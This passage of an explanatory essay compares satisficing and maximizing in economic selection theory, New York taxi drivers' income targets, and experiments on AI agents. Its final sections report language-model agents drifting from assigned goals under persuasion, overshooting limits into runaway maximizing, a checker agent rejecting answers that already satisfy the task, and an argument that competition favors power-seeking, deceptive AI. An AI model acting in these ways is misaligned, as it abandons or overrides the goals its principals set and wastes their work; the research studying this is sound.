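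The theorem also counts every reassignment of utilities equally, but people don't choose goals for their machines at random. It applies to agents that can bring about any of the outcomes they choose among. A player pressing buttons at random would probably die early, even though most of the game's possible endings require survival. The theorem compares goals at a single choice, so it doesn't imply that a satisficer's standards rise over time or that it will replace itself with a maximizer. The theorem does show that a modest threshold is not enough to keep an agent away from power if the agent is indifferent among everything above that threshold.

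### Language models that stop

The arguments so far concern idealized agents. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) noted that the language models of the time did not obviously have problems with reflective stability. They proposed that these problems might appear in later models that step back from a task to reconsider their priorities and have unstable preferences. Such a model could abandon a limit on its behavior without calculating that a maximizer would serve it better.

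In February 2026, Jemal Young asked on an online forum, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* He argued that current models are satisficers and don't seem to keep trying to make success more certain. Developers train them to be helpful, which has no natural end point, but "they stop just fine". He thought open-ended goals were more likely to come from training, for example if developers rewarded a model for accumulating points without limit. He thought it very unlikely that a model trained on bounded tasks would acquire an open-ended goal by accident, since simpler habits would work as well and training may penalize wasted computation.

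One commenter replied that models stop mainly because they lose track of long tasks, and that a more capable model with the same values would maximize. The runs that Zheng and colleagues analyzed give the first claim some support, because the models' scores did not predict when they stopped. An agent that quits without regard to its results isn't satisficing, so we can infer little from its stopping about what a more capable agent would do. Its stopping also isn't evidence of a hidden wish to maximize.

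Another commenter argued that an agent is rarely indifferent between two options, since there is nearly always some slight reason to favor one. This is a problem for any satisficer that counts all acceptable options as equal. If it breaks ties using even a faint preference for more utility, it will pick the acceptable option with the highest utility, and so behave as a maximizer without changing its threshold or its program. A faint preference for less effort or disruption would instead lead it to do only as much as the target requires.

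## Does competition push satisficers toward maximizing?

Even if a satisficer keeps its target and does not rewrite itself, its rivals may keep gaining customers and money after it stops. Economists have debated whether such rivals eventually drive it out. Most of the debate is about firms, because economists usually assume that firms maximize profit, and the best-known defense of that assumption is that firms that don't will go bankrupt.

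Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a firm survives by making a profit, whatever its motives, and that the profit need not be the largest possible. The firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, who may be lazy or ignorant. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. Before long, only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an observer might wrongly credit them with foresight.

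Even a long record of success may be luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Suppose two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

Alchian's test for survival is pass or fail, like Simon's two-valued payoff. A firm passes if it covers its costs, even if it could have earned more. Alchian also doubted that managers could use maximum profit as a guide. When conditions keep changing, a manager can't compare this year's result with what another policy would have earned, and can only judge a policy tolerable or intolerable.

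Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that even if habit or chance determines what a firm does, the firm will prosper and expand if it acts as a well-informed maximizer would, and will lose resources if it doesn't. Economists could therefore treat the surviving firms as maximizers. If he was right, a satisficing firm has to behave like a maximizer or disappear.

### When only the best method breaks even

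In *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, Winter (1971) showed that, under certain conditions, firms that look for better methods only when their profits fall short can still reach the same outcome as maximizers.

Suppose bakeries can make a loaf for $3, $2.50 or $2, depending on their method. A bakery that makes money keeps its method and expands, and one that loses money shrinks and tries another method. If bread sells for $2.80, bakeries using the $2.50 method are satisfied. As they expand, the price falls toward $2.50. A single bakery with the $2 method still makes money at that price, so it keeps expanding. The price drops below $2.50, and every other bakery starts to lose money and try other methods. The price settles at $2, where only the cheapest method breaks even.

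Every bakery's aspiration level is still to break even, but competition has made the best method the only one that meets it. A satisficing bakery now has to find the same method that a maximizing one would look for.

The example depends on three conditions. Someone has to try the $2 method, which is presumably why Winter's title includes the phrase "innovating remnant". If nobody does, the price settles at $2.50 and the owners of the surviving bakeries are content. The bakery with the best method must also keep expanding. If its owner is happy with one shop, the price barely moves and the others can carry on. And bakeries that lose money need enough time to find the better method before they close.

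In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Winter and Nelson developed the idea that firms follow decision rules, search for new ones, and grow by reinvesting what they earn. If prices are fixed and every firm can use the same technology, one rule is always the most profitable, and the firms that use it grow fastest. But they recognized that which rules are more profitable may change with market conditions. For example, a rule that earns the most when bread is scarce may not do so after its users have doubled the supply. Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) examines Winter's 1964 attempt to identify when maximizers would win.

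The argument also changes when firms are large enough to affect one another. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and the price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If each sells 4 units, the price is $4 and each earns $16. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output. But if one sells 5, the price falls to $3, and it earns $15 while its rival earns $12. It gives up $1 of profit to reduce its rival's by $4. If the poorer firm fails first, this behavior can outlast profit maximization. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls it "spiteful". The surviving firm in this example is not a satisficer, so evidence against Friedman is not necessarily evidence that satisficers survive.

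### Earning more and keeping more

A firm's growth depends on both how much it earns and how much of its earnings the owner reinvests. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) study a model in which each firm has one owner, who can save only by reinvesting in it. Production takes one period, doubling the inputs doubles the output, and everyone foresees prices correctly. They prove that if two owners are equally patient, but one's firm maximizes profit and earns a consistently higher return, the other firm's share of the economy's capital shrinks to zero.

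Suppose a maximizing firm earns 10% a year and a satisficing firm earns 8%. If both owners start with the same wealth, spend 5% of it each year and reinvest the rest, the maximizer's owner is about six times as rich as the satisficer's after a century. But if the satisficer's owner spends only 2%, that owner's wealth grows by about 5.8% a year, compared with 4.5% for the maximizer's owner, and is 3.6 times as large after a century. An owner who satisfices as a manager can therefore still end up richer than a maximizer by being content to spend less.

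Even where only maximizers survive, the economy may not behave as standard economic models predict. When firms reinvest more, they produce more in the next period, which lowers prices and changes which firms are most profitable. Blume and Easley give examples in which these changes continue indefinitely, in cycles or in irregular patterns that never repeat, and the economy stays inefficient.

If all investors correctly predict how each firm will do, they refuse to fund the remaining satisficers. No selection takes place in that case, because the satisficers never open for business. If investors disagree, some may fund a firm that doesn't maximize. Blume and Easley construct cases in which those investors grow richer despite their mistaken expectations and keep the firm going.

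### Why a profit maximizer can be sure to fail

All this leaves out bankruptcy through bad luck. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, include it and reach the opposite of Friedman's conclusion. In their model, a firm that maximizes profit eventually fails with probability 1, while many firms that don't have some chance of lasting forever.

In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm's earnings vary at random around an average and go into a reserve. The firm fails if the reserve runs out. The owner decides how much to pay out and when, and may also be able to choose among policies that differ in average earnings and risk. No policy is free of risk, and extra capital brings diminishing returns. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected total of all payouts, with later payouts discounted at the rate of interest. They considered counting earnings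 instead, but an owner who maximized earnings would never pay investors anything.

A dollar in the reserve protects the firm against a run of losses, but the owner hasn't received it. Each extra dollar adds less protection as the reserve grows, so above some level an extra dollar is worth more paid out than kept. An owner who maximizes profit pays out exactly what exceeds that level. The reserve therefore never grows past that level, and a long enough run of losses can always exhaust it. The risk may be tiny in any one year, but it doesn't fade as the firm gets older, so the firm eventually fails.

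Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and starts with a reserve of $8 million. If the interest rate is 5%, Dutta and Radner's equations give a ceiling of about $8.4 million and an average life of about 120 years. A more cautious owner of an identical firm pays out $500,000 a year and lets the rest accumulate. The chance that this firm never fails is

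1 − e^(−2 × (average earnings − payout) × starting reserve / variance of earnings),

or about 86%. Its reserve grows by half a million dollars a year on average, so the longer it lasts, the safer it tends to become.

Investors have reason to prefer the first firm, because its expected payouts are worth about $19.6 million today, compared with $9.3 million for the cautious firm. Dutta and Radner therefore had to explain why anyone would fund an owner who doesn't maximize profit.

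They answer that some firms have better opportunities than others. Investors demand the going rate of return, which is the most that the weakest funded firm can offer, so that firm's owner has to maximize profit. The owner of a better firm can pay investors the same rate and have money left over. For instance, the owner can run the firm as a maximizer would but leave their own share of the payouts in the reserve. Investors then get what they could have earned elsewhere, and the firm has a chance of surviving forever.

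This reasoning fails if anyone can copy the best firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then fund only copies that maximize profit. If copying takes any time, the early differences between firms leave some owners free not to maximize.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks extends the selection argument to AI systems, and argues that competition among companies and militaries will favor systems that gain power and deceive others. Software can be copied much faster than a factory, which would remove one of the protections that satisficing firms have in Dutta and Radner's model. Which systems spread would still depend on what buyers and developers reward, and they may prefer a system that stops when it has finished a task.

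### How much the survivors prove

Dutta and Radner also consider what happens when new firms keep arriving. Maximizers have a finite average life, so their number levels off. The number of firms that never fail keeps growing, so eventually nearly all firms are non-maximizers.

That can take a very long time. Suppose ten maximizers and one cautious firm, all like those in the example, open every year. The number of maximizers levels off at about 1,200, and the cautious firms take about 1,400 years to outnumber them. If the interest rate were 10%, a maximizer would hold a smaller reserve and last only about 28 years on average, so the cautious firms would outnumber the maximizers sooner. Over a few decades, though, a profit maximizer with a good reserve is in little danger, and the theorem is little help in predicting which firms to expect.

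Counting firms can also mislead, because the most common type of firm may not control the most resources. Dutta and Radner describe a model by Dutta and Sundaram (1992) in which firms that aim to survive come to dominate the population, while a few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

Takeovers could also change the result, because a firm with a huge reserve could attract a buyer who would pay the money out to shareholders. Dutta and Radner leave takeovers out of their model, but suggest that the cost of a takeover battle would let owners hold a larger reserve than a profit maximizer would, though perhaps not an unlimited one.

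The surviving firms are not all satisficers. An owner who wanted only the best chance of survival would pay out nothing and choose the policy with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance. That owner is a maximizer with a different goal. The cautious owner who pays out a steady $500,000 is more like a satisficer, but the firm's reserve still has no upper limit. If the owner capped the reserve at any fixed amount and paid out the excess, the firm would again be certain to fail eventually. An observer who saw only the reserve growing decade after decade might reasonably suspect drift toward maximizing.

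### Risk, patience and accurate beliefs

Maximizing an average can be a poor way to grow even if nobody goes bankrupt. In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, which Dutta and Radner summarize, people make risky investments, and the rule most likely to succeed need not maximize utility.

Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 80% or lose 60% each year. It gains 10% on average, so an investor who maximizes expected wealth puts everything into it every year. Over one good year and one bad year, that investor's wealth is multiplied by 1.8 × 0.4, or 0.72. An investor who puts in a quarter of their wealth each year and keeps the rest in cash multiplies it by 1.2 × 0.85, or 1.02. The first investor has the higher expected wealth because of a small chance of an enormous fortune, but the second is almost certain to be richer in the long run.

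Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that attitudes to risk don't affect who survives in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event. Survival depends instead on how patient people are and how accurate their beliefs are.

To see why beliefs matter, suppose two equally patient investors bet on a fair coin, and each divides their money according to the probabilities they believe in. One correctly puts half on heads and half on tails. The other puts 70% on heads and 30% on tails. Each head multiplies the ratio of the second investor's wealth to the first's by 1.4, and each tail multiplies it by 0.6, so one head and one tail together multiply it by 0.84. If they start with equal wealth and 50 of 100 tosses land heads, the second investor ends with about 1/6,000 of the first's wealth.

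The people in this model all maximize some utility, so the result doesn't directly cover someone who stops at "good enough". But it suggests that a competitor's lack of ambition may matter less than whether it saves and whether it knows the odds. A satisficer that stopped gathering information too early would be vulnerable because it might not know the odds. Blume and Easley found that in incomplete markets, people's preferences can affect who survives, and selection for accurate beliefs can fail. They later showed that the survival conditions from this research are necessary but not sufficient, so a trader may meet them all and still not survive.

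### Targets set by rivals

A satisficer can also base its aspiration level on its rivals' performance, as when a manager aims for the average profit in the industry. The level then rises whenever those rivals do better, even if the manager's own results and needs haven't changed.

Competitors that each aim to at least match the average can all be satisfied only if their results are equal. If each aims to beat its best rival, at most one can succeed, so firms with this target will never all be satisfied, however high their profits. Even if the leader relaxes, the others will still try to overtake it.

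The economist Huw Dixon showed in 2000 that firms that aim to earn the average can end up colluding without any agreement. Suppose there are 100 separate markets, each with two firms like those that sold 4 units each and earned $16. A firm that earns at least the average over all 100 markets keeps its output, and one that earns less tries a different output at random.

If every firm sells 4 units, they all earn the average and nothing changes. Suppose that in one market both firms happen to cut their output to 3. The price there rises to $6, and each earns $18. The overall average rises to $16.02, so all the other firms now earn slightly less than average and start to experiment. Some pairs happen to choose 3 units each and stop, because two firms in a market can't earn more than $36 between them, so the average can't exceed $18. Each such pair raises the average the others have to reach.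 The experiments end only when every firm earns $18.

The firms reach the highest joint profit, though none of them is trying to maximize, and their customers pay $6 instead of $4. The result depends on whom the firms compare themselves with. If each firm instead wanted to earn more than the other firm in its market, neither would be satisfied with selling 3 units each. One could get ahead by selling 4, which would earn it $20 and its rival $15. The rival would then have reason to respond, and if each kept trying to increase its lead, the price could fall to zero.

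### Cooperation between satisficers

Firms and people can also adjust their aspirations to their own past results while their actions affect one another's results. In 1998, Karandikar, Mookherjee, Ray and Vega-Redondo introduced a simple rule for this, in which an agent repeats its last action if the result met its aspiration level and otherwise changes with some probability. The level moves part of the way toward each result, like the salesperson's target, and occasionally a random shock raises or lowers it. They found that agents following this rule can sustain cooperation.

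Suppose two shops each earn 2 if both charge high prices and 1 if both charge low prices. If only one charges a low price, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. A shop that maximizes today's earnings will always charge the low price, so two such shops earn 1 each. Two satisficers that have grown used to earning 2 are content to keep their prices high.

If a jolt makes one shop want more, it may cut its price and earn 3. The other shop then earns nothing and is likely to cut its price too. Both now earn 1, but their aspiration levels are still near 2, so they keep changing prices until they both happen to charge high prices again. They return to high prices only if their aspiration levels fall slowly, because otherwise both would soon be content with 1.

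The same features help when two people have to divide something. In Napel's *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (2002), one player either offers an equal split, which gives both players 2, or proposes to take 3 and leave 1. The other player can reject the unequal split, leaving both with nothing. Napel proves that if jolts are rare and aspiration levels move slowly, players who follow the rule spend almost no time in disagreement. Which split they settle on depends on how the jolts are distributed.

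In one simulation of 20 million rounds, the players divided the total equally 62% of the time, divided it unequally 37% of the time, and disagreed in 1.5% of rounds. Standard game theory predicts the unequal split, since a player who maximizes would rather have 1 than nothing. Players did better individually if they were slow to lower their aspirations or to change their action after a big disappointment. But when both players were slow to change their actions, they disagreed more often and earned less in total.

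Whether adapting levels lead to efficient results, the question in *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels*, therefore depends partly on how fast they adapt and partly on the other players. If a satisficing shop faces a maximizer that always charges a low price, the satisficer earns 1 at best, and its level drifts down until 1 is enough. The maximizer also earns no more than 1 most of the time, less than the 2 that a pair of satisficers would earn. So satisficers can outperform such maximizers when the satisficers mostly deal with one another, though a more farsighted maximizer would see the benefit of keeping prices high.

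### When satisficers lose, last or win

Competition is likely to remove satisficers, or make them act as maximizers, under these conditions:

- More efficient rivals keep expanding after they have met their own needs, until only the best method breaks even.
- Satisficers earn lower returns and their owners save no more than the owners of rival firms.
- Investors can fund unlimited copies of the best firm at once.

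It can tolerate them in other cases:

- They have an advantage, such as a better product or location, that lets them pay investors the going rate without maximizing profit.
- The most efficient firms stop growing, or nobody has tried the best method.
- Investors with different expectations keep funding them.

It can favor them when restraint itself improves their prospects:

- Bad luck can ruin a firm, and modest payouts let it build a reserve that keeps growing.
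- They deal repeatedly with other satisficers, and mutual restraint pays better than undercutting.

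## Do people and AI agents keep to a target over many steps?

Trip records from New York cab drivers have given economists an unusually clear view of how people decide to stop working. A typical driver leases a cab for a twelve-hour shift, pays a fixed fee plus fuel, keeps the fares, and can go home at any time. After every trip the driver decides whether to continue, and the records show how much they have earned so far. Unlike the students who searched lists of sums in a laboratory, drivers make this decision every working day, and their living depends on it.

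Suppose a driver aims to earn $240 a day. This takes twelve hours on a slow day that brings in $20 an hour, and eight hours on a good day that brings in $30 an hour. Over the two days, the driver works 20 hours and earns $480. Without the daily target, the driver could earn more in the same 20 hours, making $500 by working ten hours each day or $520 by working eight hours on the slow day and twelve on the good one.

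Economists measure this behavior by the wage elasticity of hours, which is the percentage change in hours worked when hourly earnings rise by 1%. The elasticity is −1 for a driver who always stops after earning the same amount, but it should be positive for one who weighs the pay for another hour against the effort, at least when the rise in earnings is temporary.

### The dispute over daily targets

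Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, found that in two of their three samples, drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. For inexperienced drivers, the wage elasticity of hours averaged about −1, as expected if they stop work when they reach a daily income target.

Such estimates can be wrong because hourly earnings are calculated by dividing income by hours. If a record shows ten hours for a driver who worked eight, it overstates the hours and understates the hourly earnings, which creates a false negative relationship between the two. To address this, Camerer and colleagues used other drivers' earnings on the same date to judge how good the day was. With this method, the elasticity in the two larger samples was between about −0.9 and −1.3.

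The economist Henry Farber objected that this doesn't remove factors that affect all drivers on the same day. On a holiday, for example, many drivers may stay at home, and those who work may earn more per hour but also want to finish early. The two larger samples covered only eight and three days, so a few unusual days could have strongly influenced the results. The third sample covered three weeks and showed no clear effect, but it included only 13 drivers.

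Farber studied individual decisions to stop. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), he found that the hours a driver had worked predicted stopping, but income had no significant effect after he accounted for differences between drivers and other circumstances. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), he estimated each driver's target from their behavior. Drivers became much more likely to stop once they reached their target, but it varied a great deal from day to day, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it.

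Crawford and Meng (2008), in *New York City Cabdrivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, reanalyzed Farber's data on the assumption that drivers have a target for hours as well as income. They set each target at the driver's average for that day of the week. A driver who expects to earn $200 in eight hours might reach $200 after six hours on a good day, but have only $150 after eight hours on a bad one. Crawford and Meng found that the target drivers were likely to reach first strongly influenced when they stopped. This was the income target when hourly earnings were better than expected, and the hours target when they were worse.

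Electronic records of every New York taxi trip changed the dispute. *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2014) used them to study over 5 million shifts from 2009 to 2013. The raw figures still gave a slightly negative elasticity of hours worked with respect to hourly earnings, at −0.10. When Farber used other drivers' earnings to measure how good each day was, the elasticity was 0.59, so drivers worked about 6% longer when hourly earnings were 10% higher. About a quarter of regular day-shift drivers and a ninth of night-shift drivers had negative individual elasticities (a third and a seventh in the version published in 2015), but almost none were below −0.5.

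A popular explanation of why cabs are scarce in the rain is that drivers find passengers quickly, reach their earnings targets early and go home. But Farber found that drivers don't earn more per hour when it rains, because they spend more time with passengers but traffic moves more slowly. About 7% fewer cabs are on the street, probably because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

### A target that lasts a few hours

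Farber's results are strong evidence against a fixed daily target, but his test could miss a target that moves during the day. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, looked for a moving target in the records of all New York cab trips in 2013, which covered 5.8 million usable shifts by more than 37,000 drivers.

After eight and a half hours of work, about the median length of a shift, a driver who finishes a trip has a 13.2% chance of stopping. Thakral and Tô estimated that an extra $26, or 10% of the day's income, raises this to about 13.6%, or to about 14.6% if the driver earned the money in the eighth hour. Extra money from the first four hours makes little or no difference. Ten more minutes of work raise the chance to just over 14%, so an extra $26 has about the same effect as four more minutes of driving, or about a quarter of an hour if earned in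 the eighth hour.

Thakral and Tô explain this by proposing that a driver's target follows expectations with a delay. When earnings differ from what the driver expected, the target moves by about 40% of the difference within an hour and 90% within four hours. Suppose a driver expects to make $270, and a lucky airport trip brings in $50 more than usual. After an hour the target has risen to $290, so the driver is $30 ahead. After four hours it has risen to $315, and the driver is only $5 ahead. The salesperson's monthly target adjusts by the same rule, but the driver's adjusts over hours.

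It also explains why earlier studies reached different results. A test for a fixed daily target gives equal weight to everything earned that day, so it averages the strong effect of recent earnings with the zero effect of morning earnings.

Even with a fixed target, the drivers in these models would not be strict satisficers, who would give no weight to a dollar above the target. Thakral and Tô estimate that a dollar below the target matters about 2.6 times as much to a driver as a dollar above it. Drivers who have earned what they expected therefore still want more money, but less urgently than before.

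### Target or tiredness?

A driver who goes home after a lucrative hour may have reached an income target or may be tired. Tiredness depends on how much the driver has worked, not on how much the work paid, so to separate the two explanations we need cases where drivers did the same work for different pay.

Comparing drivers with equal hours only partly accounts for tiredness, because a busy hour can be more tiring than a quiet one. Thakral and Tô therefore used the speed of nearby cabs to isolate differences in earnings caused by traffic. When traffic flows well, a driver covers more miles and earns more in the same time, without necessarily trying harder. Recent earnings from faster traffic still had a strong effect on stopping, though the estimates were less precise. The effect was also not much larger late in a long shift, as we would expect if tiredness explained it.

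They also considered whether drivers stop after a good hour because they expect a bad one next. But good hours tend to be followed by more good hours, so a driver who wanted only to maximize earnings would have a reason to keep driving.

*Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* examines drivers in Singapore whose passengers cancel bookings or fail to appear. A no-show takes time and effort but brings in no fare, so a driver who stops when tired would tend to go home sooner, while a driver with an income target would work longer. The drivers' responses supported the income-target explanation.

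A gift of money would be a cleaner test because it involves no work, but its timing matters. Thakral and Tô point out that if workers receive unexpected cash in the morning, their targets may have risen to include it by the time they decide whether to stop. Workers could then have a target even if the gift didn't change their hours.

Targets for hours are harder to detect than targets for money, so the evidence for them is less convincing. Someone who always stops after nine hours may have a target of nine hours, but they may also be tired by then or have promised to be home for dinner.

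### What experience changes

If targets cost drivers money, experienced drivers might learn to ignore them. Camerer and colleagues found that elasticities were closer to −1 among inexperienced drivers. Farber also found that elasticity rose with experience, though his estimates were higher. Among drivers who were absent from the 2009 records and started later, elasticity was about 0.3 in their second week, 0.6 after six months and 0.7 from the third year on.

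Part of this rise in elasticity could have come from unsuited drivers leaving the job. In their first 12 shifts, drivers who never worked more than 12 had an elasticity of 0.08, compared with 0.20 to 0.23 for those who stayed longer. But elasticity also rose among the drivers who stayed, so most of the change seems to come from learning.

Thakral and Tô did not find that new drivers reacted more strongly to recent earnings, or that the reaction faded as they gained experience. This may be compatible with drivers learning to recognize good days and work longer on them. Even after learning that, a driver with an earnings target may still be tempted to go home after an unusually good hour.

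A target can also keep people at work. In *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson studied 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya, many of whom aimed to earn the cash they needed that day. Dupas and Robinson suggest that drivers set this target to keep themselves from quitting early, which is tempting because the work is exhausting. A driver who dropped the target might therefore work less. The target resembles the stated limits in Selten's experiment, which steadied people's risk-taking.

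### AI agents that lose their goal

An AI agent usually works from a growing record of what it has seen and done. Several experiments suggest that this record can cause the agent to stray from its goal, a problem researchers call goal drift.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund and told each either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The models then received news stories and investor emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to switch to it. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1, where 0 meant that a model invested as it would have without this pressure.

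All four models drifted. With a plain instruction, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models with the emissions goal. The models were therefore more easily talked out of maximizing profit than into it, though the messages used may not have been equally persuasive. A firmer instruction to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift significantly. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting.

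*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted from the profit goal in 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted. Some continued in the wrong direction, and others seemed to recognize the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently held to the original goal.

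The record of earlier steps can also make a model keep pursuing a goal it should give up. In another test, Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instructions to make the goal minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched.

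Losing a goal is different from turning a bounded goal into an unbounded one. An agent told to keep about 100 spare parts in a warehouse has lost the goal if it forgets to order parts or starts cutting costs instead. It has drifted toward maximizing if it keeps ordering parts after it has 100. The investment tests mostly measure the first problem. Their goal was to maximize profit, so a model that drifted away from it became less of a profit maximizer.

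One part of the experiment by Arike and colleagues comes closer to the second problem. They gave the agent a temporary goal, such as making profits until the fund reached $5 billion, after which it had to return to cutting emissions. An agent that went on pursuing profit would be treating a bounded target as an unbounded one. Drift was worse when the temporary phase lasted longer. But a high drift score does not necessarily mean that the agent is still pursuing the temporary goal. Menon and colleagues ran a similar test in which cutting emissions was the temporary goal and models continued from an older model's record. Many models put new money into shares that suited the original goal but failed to sell the shares bought for the temporary one.

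### When a target stops being a limit

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested more directly whether models keep to an upper limit. It ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, through four simple simulations. Each model did ten runs of each simulation, at 100 steps per run. At every step the model received the rules, the current figures and the full history of its actions and rewards, and replied with one or two numbers.

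| Simulation | Task | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renewable resource | Harvest potatoes steadily while leaving enough to regrow | Haiku tended to take too much and GPT-4o mini too little |
| One level | Keep a level within 10 units of its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two levels | Keep two independent levels within 10 units of their targets | Both models sometimes drove one level far above its target |
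| Two totals | Divide up to ten units a step between two totals, with diminishing returns to each | Both models tended to feed one total and neglect the other |

In the second and third simulations, the levels moved up or down at random at each step. The model could raise a level but not lower it, so after an overshoot it had to wait for the level to fall. The models could do this with one level, but with two they often did well at first and then went wrong. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one of them until it was over 200 units too high.

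In the most extreme run, the problem started earlier, at step 8, when GPT-4o mini began overfeeding one level. From step 31, it increased the dose by five units almost every time, from 15 to 325. The level finished 10,978 units above the target, although the tolerated band was 10. The simulation gave one point for each unit added and deducted ten for each unit of excess, so at step 99 the model gained 325 points for the dose and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

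These penalties make the result harder to interpret. The models had instructions to "optimise for the best rewards", so they were not satisficers, but a competent maximizer of those rewards would have stayed close to the target. The model instead behaved as if more were always better, while its score collapsed. Its observable behavior drifted toward maximizing, but this differs greatly from the case of Armstrong's satisficer, which becomes a maximizer because that helps it reach its target.

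The fourth simulation produced a similar imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 on it gave all ten to the first total. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. The reward for a unit was roughly inversely proportional to the total it went to, so by then a unit added to the smaller total would have earned about seven times as much. An explicit hint to balance the two totals improved results but did not prevent such failures.

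Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four possible explanations:

- The models imitate their own past actions, continuing the pattern in the record instead of responding to the current figures.
- When they are unsure, they fall back on the assumption that more reward is always better.
- Their training may have added different rewards together, which can make it acceptable to pursue one goal and neglect the rest.
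- A long, repetitive task gradually shifts their internal state toward more erratic behavior.

Imitation best explains the details of the worst run, since 15, 20, 25 is an easy sequence to continue. GPT-4o mini also repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 potatoes, though the task didn't call for it. Arike and colleagues found that drift was correlated with a growing tendency to match patterns as the record lengthened, and the newer models that continued another model's drift may have been doing something similar. But imitation alone doesn't explain why the models handled one level and failed with two. Perhaps a second level makes the current figures harder to interpret, so the model relies more on the pattern.

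One way to test whether imitation is the main cause would be to hide the history from the model. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that a model could do these tasks well without the history. If imitation is the main cause, a model that sees only the current levels should rarely drift into runaway maximizing.

The experiment shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. Some runs succeeded from start to finish, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected the published examples to illustrate failures. They report no overall failure rates, but readers could calculate them from the logs they released. Both models were small and are now two years old. Newer models did much better than GPT-4o mini at keeping a goal under pressure, so they may not share its trouble with two levels.

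### Stopping too soon and too late

Agents can also stop too early. In the programming and research runs that Zheng and colleagues analyzed, models often quit when more work would have improved their scores. An agent that settles for its first attempt is satisficing only if it has checked that the attempt meets a suitable standard.

Other agents keep searching after they have found the fact they need, which *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes as a common failure. In the paper's example, an agent had to identify an actress before it could answer a question about her. Its first search gave her name, but it made three more searches about the same film instead of moving on.

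The agent in this example failed to notice that one step was complete. It was not trying to keep improving its answer to the whole question. Shen and colleagues count this as goal drift because a temporary goal has displaced the main one. On their account, an agent that puts too much effort into a single step can fail a task it had enough time and information to finish.

Something similar happens when one agent checks the work of others. Shen and colleagues describe a checker that repeatedly rejects answers that already satisfy the task, because it puts too much weight on its own goal of accepting only answers that are beyond doubt. The team then keeps revising, which can turn a success into a failure. Because the checker's standard is higher than the task requires, the team behaves like the system that kept trying to become more certain that it had painted a car pink.

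One proposed remedy is a separate agent that watches the work and intervenes when it goes off course. After training, this supervisor raised scores by an average of 6.7 points on seven sets of questions, intervening about once per task. Without training, it added only 1.8 points, and it made results worse when it supervised a team of agents with five different roles. This suggests that a capable model can lack the skill to judge when another agent has done enough. But the gains include every kind of correction, so we can't tell how much came from ending searches sooner.
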